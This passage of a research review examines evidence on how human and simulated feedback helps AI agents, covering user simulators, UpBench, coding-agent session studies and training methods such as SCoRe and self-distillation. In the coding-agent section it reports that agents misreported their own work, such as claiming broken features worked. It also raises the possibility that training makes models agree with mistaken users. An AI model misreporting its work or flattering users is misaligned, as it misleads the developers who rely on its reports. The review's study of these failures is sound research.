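| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
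| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulation creates an "easy mode" for agents. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, while people often left the agent to ask for them. People also complained when something went wrong, whereas a simulated customer might politely offer another email address.

This is a likely explanation for the higher success rates, but probably not the only one. The people in the study were also playing customers, each following a written description of what the customer wanted. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one, so a participant who forgets a detail can make the agent fail. Participants also disagreed with the check, judging 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful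 or only partly successful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues use an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores, to measure how closely simulated users match people. Four scores cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers how the user rates the agent afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

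Simulated users also rate the agent more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. A researcher who uses the same model to simulate the user and rate the result may therefore overestimate how well the agent works and how much people would like it.

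Simulated users are most useful for studying the effect of information. AppWorld-UL measures how much worse GPT-5.5 performs when it has to ask for a missing fact, and that drop probably depends little on whether the user is polite. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues limited their simulated user to a fixed list of questions and answers because one with more freedom can itself cause a success or a failure.

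A simulated user is a poorer substitute for a real person when the result depends on what people volunteer or notice, or how long they stay patient. In the experiment on requirements documents, this could distort the comparison between structured questions and free conversation in either direction. Free conversation relies on the user to bring up what matters, and simulated users tend to bring up more than people do, so structured questions might have a larger advantage with real people. But real people may also tire of a long questionnaire and start choosing options at random, which would reduce that advantage.

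Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulated user behave like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people. The study covers only customer service and mostly English-speaking participants in the United States, so the gap may be larger or smaller in programming or research.

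Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The two experiments above with the largest gains from simulated users have not been checked this way. The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI worked on different tasks from the simulated users, and only one person answered the structured questions.

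## Evidence from paid work and deployed agents

Clients and developers who use agents for their own work decide when it is finished and deal with the consequences of mistakes. Evidence about such work comes from a test on past freelance jobs and from records of people using agents, mostly for programming.

### Freelance jobs with expert feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The jobs included engineering drawings, translations, spreadsheets and short programs. All were simple, fixed-price jobs, and 90% paid between $10 and $200, according to Upwork, which publishes the same results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index.

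For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria. An agent was counted as completing the job if its work met every criterion marked critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer explained which criteria it had missed and why, and the agent tried again using its earlier work and these comments.

| Agent | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain | Retried failures completed |
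|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 19.0% |

The last column excludes failed jobs that were never retried. Based on the other figures, each agent had between 22 and 36 of these. The agents recovered 19%, 16% and 17% of all first failures, a share called the normalized gain.

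Upwork advertises an increase of "up to 70%" in completed jobs. That figure is the relative gain for GPT-5, which completed about 63 jobs alone and 108 with an expert's comments. Even with the comments, GPT-5 failed two thirds of the jobs and completed fewer than Claude did alone, so a client using GPT-5 would have gained more by switching to Claude than by paying for feedback.

Upwork makes money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in the result. In the company's announcement, *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost in Work*, Rabinovich (2025) writes that the findings validate its "core thesis" that people and AI work best together. He also acknowledges that jobs this simple make up less than 6% of Upwork's sales volume, and that the rubrics do not cover tone or style, so a client might reject work that counts as complete.

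The gains varied with the kind of work. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 30% to 51% on 91 engineering and architecture jobs and from 7% to 24% on 59 sales and marketing jobs. Claude gained only 4 points in engineering, where it started at 56%.

### The missing second attempt

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of the comments from a "second-chance" effect, because they did not have the agents retry the same failed jobs without feedback.

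That effect could be large. With an expert's comments, GPT-5 and Gemini completed 19% and 18% of the jobs they retried, compared with the 20% that each completed on the first attempt. Independent retries would probably have completed less than 20% of the failed jobs, because those jobs are harder than average, but the data do not show how much less. Even for retries without comments, a person or a test would have to identify the failed jobs.

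It is also unclear how much new information the comments gave the agents. In the published procedure, the agent has the rubric from the start, so the comments add only a verdict on each criterion and the reasons for it. Such verdicts can still help considerably, as they did in RefineBench.

Some rubrics seem to contain details that the client never gave. In one of Upwork's sample jobs, a company wants a 500-word medical blog post and promises to supply the topic later. The rubric requires a particular title about the causes of obesity and several mentions of a particular doctor. Unless the client's attachment included these details, an agent could learn them only from the rubric or the feedback.

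Comments probably could not have fixed some other failures. The agents had no web access, but another sample job required a spreadsheet of all the banks listed on a website.

Claude also made a third attempt after another round of comments. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve to its three scores and estimated that its completion rate would level off at about 57%. The curve has three adjustable parameters, so a good fit to three scores is no evidence that the estimate is right. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but Claude's later attempts built on its earlier ones.

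### When expert feedback is worth its price

Attempts with feedback took longer. Yi and colleagues plot the time taken with and without feedback, but the variables they list include only the length of each agent's attempt, not the evaluator's time. Under their instructions, each criterion should take less than one or two minutes to check, so checking a rubric with 15 criteria could take up to roughly half an hour, plus the time to write comments.

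To decide whether the feedback is worthwhile, Yi and colleagues compare the expected net value of each approach, which is the chance of success times the value of the finished job, minus the cost. Feedback pays for itself if the job is worth more than

V* = extra cost / extra chance of success

If the evaluator's half hour costs $10, feedback is worth its cost for GPT-5 only when the job is worth more than about $71 to the client, because feedback raised the model's chance of success by 14 percentage points. For Claude, which gained 11.5 points, the threshold is about $87. Many of the jobs in the test paid less than this, although a job can be worth more to the client than it pays.

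For very valuable jobs, the same reasoning favours hiring a person to do all the work, because a failure costs more than the agent saves. Yi and colleagues find a middle range of job values in which an agent with feedback is the best choice. They warn that the limits of this range come from a simulation and will shift with the model, the task and the cost of labour.

### Interventions in research at OpenAI

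More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's use of its own agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI does not define "intervention", which could mean correcting the agent, supplying a missing fact, granting permission or changing the plan. These have very different implications for how well the agent works alone.

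OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. That may well be true, but the figure does not establish it. If people also intervened in, say, 60% of the failed tasks, the interventions might have made no difference to success. Some of the successful tasks might have succeeded without help.

The demand for people's attention may grow even if each task needs less of it. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and each interruption from one agent leaves less time for the others.

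### How often developers step in

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent during 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Far more often, they objected after it had finished. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

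The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This fits AppWorld-UL, in which agents often failed to ask for a missing detail that the user would have supplied.

A session can succeed even when the user objects. A model rated most sessions as largely successful, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100. The users may be unrepresentative, because people who publish their logs are probably early and enthusiastic adopters.

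*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for those with 750 sessions behind them and roughly 20% for new users, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one in advance, but users who let the agent run have to interrupt it. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how much help the agent needs, because it can also reflect how users supervise it.

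Another summary of the study, Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, lists users' reasons for interrupting. The most common was to supply missing technical context, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent seemed stuck or slow. A further 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone, so some interruptions were not corrections.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines when the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept, and $0.92 when person and agent both wrote code. The shared sessions were about twice as fast per line. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, these figures make shared work look cheaper than it is, because the lines include those that people wrote themselves, while the cost covers only the agent and the time leaves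 out any coding before or after the session.

### What follows a correction

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what happened after developers objected. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant.

Only 9.33% of the episodes ended with a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

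Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected, so these percentages usually leave out mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed first. They therefore do not show that agents rarely correct themselves. The low rate of visible resolutions is also misleading, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Developers may also fix a small error in the code without telling the agent.

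Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 15.36% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. Many corrections may therefore repeat information the agent already had. The causes assigned by the model matched human experts' judgments 72% of the time, and the model could not determine a cause in 26.85% of episodes.

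In 22.58% of episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it did not. If the agent believed it had succeeded, it had no reason to revise its work. Self-correction was more common for malformed commands and similar errors, at about 20% of the visible resolutions. The computer often returned an error message immediately after these errors, which gave the agent outside feedback without a person stepping in.

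A correction did not reliably prevent later problems. The next session in the same project had such an episode 51.9% of the time after a session with at least one, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. The difference may be because some projects are harder or some developers complain more readily.

The value of a correction may also depend on who gives it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. When sessions ran into trouble, users rated as novices still reached a success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 4% of cases, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

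Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, estimated value and subject, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user whose session went well for other reasons might look more expert.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Ordinary records like these show how often people step in, when they do it, and how much time and effort it takes them, but they cannot show what the agent would have done without help.

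A trial at Meta shows that records can be misleading without a control group. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an observer model regularly checks a coding agent's work. If the agent is repeating itself, ignoring instructions or misusing a tool, the observer sends it a short message on how to proceed. The agent recovered in 90.9% of cases in which it received one such message, according to a judge model.

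That figure has no comparison group. In a separate test, Nanda and colleagues ran the observer on some sessions without sending its messages. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks in those sessions, compared with 15.1% when its messages were sent, which is about a fifth lower. This rate measures something different from the earlier figure, but the contrast between the two results suggests that many agents would have recovered without the message. Nanda and colleagues saw this happen in some cases where the message arrived late. When agents did not recover, it was most often because they ignored the message.

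The system's effect on people's work was smaller still. Over 15 days, Nanda and colleagues switched it on for half of the traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. Both differences were statistically significant, but the trial did not measure whether the finished code was better.

Testing human corrections in the same way would mean withholding some users' messages from the agent, which few users would accept. Simulated users are a partial substitute. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned recorded sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user and found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections.

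A user's recorded message may not apply to what a different agent does. For example, a complaint that the agent saved its changes too early is useless to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore used a model to infer what each user had wanted and what had prompted each message. A simulated user then responded to what the new agent did.

Their score also accounts for the user's effort. They multiply the share of goals that the agent met by

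(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

counting only messages after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real user sent three, its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

As a check, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. In about half of the replays, however, the simulated users asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

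These replays compare one agent with another. Researchers could estimate the value of the guidance by replaying a session with only the opening request. But many users add requirements as they go, so the agent would fail some goals only because nobody had told it about them.

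## Training experiments that turn outside feedback into a lasting skill

A correction normally lasts only for one conversation. The agent's weights stay the same, so the next user may have to make the same correction again. Training a model on feedback could make the benefit last. Researchers have pursued three aims with such training: teaching the model to correct itself, to make better use of comments, or to get the work right at the first attempt. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

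### Training a model to correct itself

The simplest approach is to collect wrong answers together with corrected versions and train the model to imitate the corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe and identified two faults in this simpler approach. The collected errors often differ from the model's own, so the model is trained to correct the wrong mistakes. It also tends to learn to write its best answer first and then barely change it.

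SCoRe used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own mistakes, in two stages. The first stage rewarded a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the model would have written before this training, so the model could increase its reward only by revising well. The second stage rewarded both answers and added a bonus when a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one. After training, the model could improve its answers to mathematics and programming problems without outside help. The training still depended on outside information, because an answer key or a set of tests determined every reward.

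Yuan and Xie trained two models together, an actor that answers and a critic that comments. They judged each comment by whether the actor's next answer was right, then trained the critic to prefer comments that led to right answers. The critic has no answer key after training, so the pair as a whole corrects itself.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, the Ministral models scored 58.2% with their first answer and 63.2% with a vote over five successive answers. The gains were smaller with Llama (2.6 points) and Qwen (1.6 points). A vote over five independent answers would usually beat a single answer too, so these figures do not show how much the critic contributed. When one model both answered and critiqued, it struggled on the harder problems, which suggests that a separate critic was useful. The models also did worse when they could see all their earlier attempts instead of only the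 latest one.

### Training a model to use comments

Untrained models often fail to act on accurate feedback, as the experiments with exact feedback showed. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, by Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats acting on feedback as a skill that a model can learn. Their method turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations like those that Cupiał and colleagues later studied, in which a teacher comments after each wrong answer until the student succeeds or runs out of turns. The teacher has information the student can't see, such as the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, and the student tries again with the whole conversation in its prompt. The reward is 1 if the student answers correctly on any turn and 0 if it runs out of turns. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's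 weights to make successful conversations more likely.

The same model can be both teacher and student, because the teacher needs extra information rather than greater ability. This makes the method easy to apply to the many existing problems with known answers.

For comparison, Klissarov and colleagues trained models without conversations, either by having them imitate solutions or by rewarding single answers (*single-turn training*). With Gemma 3 12B on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, all three methods improved the first attempt by about the same amount, but only the model trained on conversations gained a lead that grew with each comment. That model also made better use of comments on programming problems, although it had trained only on mathematics.

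The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on a private set of harder mathematics problems. On a separate set of graduate-level problems, it then nearly matched the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro over several turns of comments. The next table shows its scores with a teacher on three kinds of problem it was not trained on.

| Problems | Before training | Single-turn training | Training on conversations |
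|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was about 7 points, but two thirds of it came from the language puzzles in Linguini. Single-turn training made almost no difference to any of the three, so more practice at mathematics cannot explain the gains.

### Results without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained Gemini model on ten tasks with no teacher, such as poker, Wordle and solving a maze. Its scores rose on eight, and its average rose from 48.8 to 53.5. The paper prints averages about two points lower, with the same difference between them. After single-turn training, the average was 48.3.

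The gains were again uneven. The model's score rose from 53 to 72 on a word-grouping puzzle and from 75 to 87.5 on the mazes, but fell from 21.3 to 18.7 on code editing. Many of these tasks supply outside feedback, as when Wordle marks the correct letters after each guess. The results therefore show that the skill carries over from a teacher's comments to other kinds of feedback, which is different from self-correction.

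To get closer to self-correction, Klissarov and colleagues trained a model both to write the student's answers and to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution the teacher had used. At test time, the model criticised its own attempt and then revised it. They report that this worked even better than getting comments from a teacher who knew the solution.

This result is surprising because the teacher had more information. Learning to predict comments may also help a model make fewer errors while solving the problem. The teacher's hints may also have been less useful than they seem, and in one of the printed conversations the student finds two of them contradictory. The paper shows the result only as a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. It usually measures the share of problems solved within a given number of turns, so a verifier may still have been signaling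 when the model should stop.

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could also make models more willing to agree with mistaken users, but they did not test this. It might, because comments came only after wrong answers during training, so a model could learn that any comment means it has made a mistake.

### Training with one fixed message

Training over several turns does not always help. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Despite the paper's title, a program rather than a person checked the answers. After every wrong answer, it sent the same message, which said that the answer was incorrect or in the wrong form and asked the model to reflect and try again.

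Liu and colleagues compared single-turn training with three ways of training over several turns. The first reinforced every response in a successful conversation, including the wrong ones. The second reinforced only the final response. The third gave smaller rewards for later correct answers: 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. With up to eight turns at test time, all the models did about equally well. On separate attempts without feedback, the models trained over several turns did worse than the one trained on single turns, though the gap was smaller when later correct answers earned smaller rewards.

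These results include a small success that the title doesn't reflect. The tests used a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word, so eight attempts at a problem should be almost identical and effectively count as one. The models trained over several turns therefore started lower but ended level, so they gained more from the message. Two of the three training methods also gave them little reason to be right the first time, because they rewarded success on the last turn as much as success on the first.

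Liu and colleagues argue that training over several turns is unnecessary when a task contains all the information needed to solve it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems in the DeepMind experiments also met this condition, and training on conversations still helped Gemma without weakening its first attempts.

The lack of detail in the feedback is a more likely cause. A teacher who has the solution can say where the student went wrong, and the training can then reward the student for acting on the comment. A fixed message is the same for every error, so the student can learn little from it except to try something else. The easy problems probably mattered too, since a model that solves most of them on the first try gets little practice in recovering from mistakes. The experiments also differ in other ways, including model size. Training the same model on the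 same hard problems, once with each kind of feedback, would settle the question.

### Training a model to do without the feedback

A model that uses comments well still needs someone to write them. *Self-distillation* tries to remove that need by training the model to behave without feedback as it would behave with it. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer. Another copy, the *self-teacher*, sees the question and the feedback, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer. The training signal for each word is

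log P(word with feedback) − log P(word without feedback)

Suppose the student gave a word a probability of 0.5. If the self-teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If the self-teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is about +0.5, and training makes the word more likely. This signal can show which part of the answer was wrong, while an ordinary reward depends only on whether the whole answer was right.

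How well training turns feedback into a lasting skill depends on the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems. One received only a binary reward for right or wrong answers. The other two learned by self-distillation from a self-teacher that saw either a reference solution or a critique. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the critique, which copied the student's correct steps, replaced the first wrong step and completed the solution in the student's style. The table gives percentages for 12 answers to each of 30 test problems.

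| Training | Average accuracy | Majority vote correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the critique than with the binary reward, and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy attribute the second difference to the signal for individual words. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the student's, so the self-teacher given that solution produced a negative signal for almost every word, even in a correct answer. With the critique, the signal was positive for the correct steps and sharply negative at the error.

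Small changes to the critique could spoil this effect. If the critic wrote only "This step is correct" without copying the step, the self-teacher marked down correct work. If it copied the wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to repeat the mistake, so training would have reinforced it.

The figure of 16.11 is probably too high. With only 30 test problems, the critique's lead over the reference solution in the majority vote is four problems. Kara and Ersoy saved each model at several points during training and reported its best test score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. By the end of training, self-distillation led the binary reward by only about 8 points. The critic also saw the reference solution and wrote out the rest of the answer, so the student learned from a larger model's work as well as from a well-placed correction.

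### A failure with search agents

Self-distillation did much worse when the model had to search for information. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model made five attempts at each question. If at least one succeeded, the self-teacher received a successful attempt to use when assessing the others. The feedback was therefore an example to follow, with no comment on what had gone wrong.

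The share of successful attempts stayed near zero for much of the training. The self-teacher often answered better than the student, but the student did not learn from it. Instead, the student fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. As the student succeeded less often, it also produced fewer successful attempts for the self-teacher to use, which left the student even less to learn from.

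Yang and colleagues suggest that the successful attempt makes the self-teacher behave as if it had already found the evidence. The student still has to find that evidence, and copying the self-teacher's confidence does not help. This explanation fits the difference from mathematics, where the student can in principle work out every step from the question alone.

Part of the problem was that the self-teacher changed every time the student did. The researchers therefore made the teacher's weights a moving average of the student's, so they changed more slowly. With this change, the average score over seven sets of questions rose from 0.114 before training to 0.206, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.348. Combining ordinary reinforcement learning with the original form of self-distillation made the results worse.

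A larger outside model was also a better teacher than the model itself, raising the average score to 0.274. In a related test, the student learned less well when the outside teacher was shown a successful attempt. In MINT, giving GPT-4 a reference solution likewise made its comments on household tasks less useful.

### Learning to predict the environment's replies

Agents that use tools get a reply after almost every action, such as an error message or a customer's answer. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these replies for self-distillation. Suppose an agent tries to cancel an order with the wrong order number and receives an error. The self-teacher assesses that action with access to the error, so it should favor looking up the number first. The student has to learn this preference without access to the error.

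Their method, SELF, adds a second task, predicting the reply to each action. The next table compares it with SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method, and with ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures show the percentage of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts for τ-bench's online shop, and the percentage of tasks completed for AppWorld.

| Training | Shop, 4B model | AppWorld, 4B model | Shop, 8B model | AppWorld, 8B model |
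|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.7 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO with replies | 30.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| SDPO with replies, correct outcomes and success labels | 22.5 | 14.3 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards | 33.3 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SELF | 38.7 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

SELF did best in every column, although it used no rewards or correct answers. Extra information again hurt performance. When SDPO also had the correct outcomes, it did worse than no training.

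Most of SELF's gain depended on predicting the replies. When Guo and colleagues removed this task, the smaller model solved 29.4% of the shop tasks, hardly more than before training. Its self-teacher solved only 30.1%, even though it could see the reply to each action. With the prediction task, the self-teacher reached 46.7%. The model apparently had to learn what the replies meant before it could benefit from seeing them. Prediction without self-distillation did not help either, and the success rate fell to 20.1%.

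This may also help explain the failure with search agents. In SELF, the self-teacher is only one reply ahead of the student, and the student can learn to expect many of those replies. In the search experiment, the self-teacher had a complete solution with evidence that the student could not have predicted. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has tried adding the prediction task to the search agents. Klissarov and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where the model had to learn to predict the teacher's comments to become a good critic of its own work.

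### Corrections as labels for later training

The most direct test of a lasting benefit is whether people have to step in less often afterwards. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, applied this test to one fault, asking unnecessary questions. In their simulated workspace, a user might ask an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. Four of the five models they studied asked such questions on more than 80% of clear requests.

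Despite the paper's title, the labels came from a rule-based overseer, not from people. The overseer knew the right item, marked each unnecessary question and gave the correct action. The paper's first author and an independent annotator then checked samples of its verdicts. The independent annotator agreed with the overseer almost perfectly on 60 tasks (0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement is easier to reach here than in real work because each request in the workspace was designed to be either clear or ambiguous.

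Zavattari and colleagues first used the labels to train simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it was about to ask a question and whether it had recognised the request as clear. In four of the five models, the activity showed that the model had recognised a clear request and was about to ask anyway. When both signs were present, the researchers altered the activity to push the model towards acting.

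The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B in three runs of 200 new tasks each. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The overseer watched only some of the tasks, and on those its interventions fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions did not help, and interventions rose to 80, 66 and 82. The method also led the model to act without asking on two to four more of the roughly 100 ambiguous requests in each run. Those errors could matter more than a needless question, since the model might send the wrong draft.

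The other use was to train the models on the overseer's corrections, which makes the change permanent. Ordinary training of this kind met all the researchers' criteria in nine of ten runs on the four models other than Qwen. It failed in all three runs on Qwen, because the model also stopped asking some questions it should have asked. Qwen even began to repeat questions the user had already answered. Restricting the training to the layers involved in the decision solved this for Qwen, but worked in only one of the ten runs on the other models. The researchers wrote two rules in advance to predict which method would suit a model, and both rules failed.

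Some faults can be fixed without training. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents often asked a sensible question, received the answer and then asked again, because the software did not show them their own previous question. Once the software showed it, the fault disappeared in both models tested.

The experiment covers one-line requests and only five of the 13 model families considered. It leaves out the other eight because they almost always asked questions, almost never did, or could not keep to the reply format. It also trains away asking, a habit that many users might welcome, since agents in AppWorld-UL often failed to ask for details they needed. Corrections from real users would be harder to learn from than the overseer's, because a developer who objects to an agent's work may be pointing out an error, changing the request or expressing a personal preference. Only the error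 is something the agent should avoid with everyone else.
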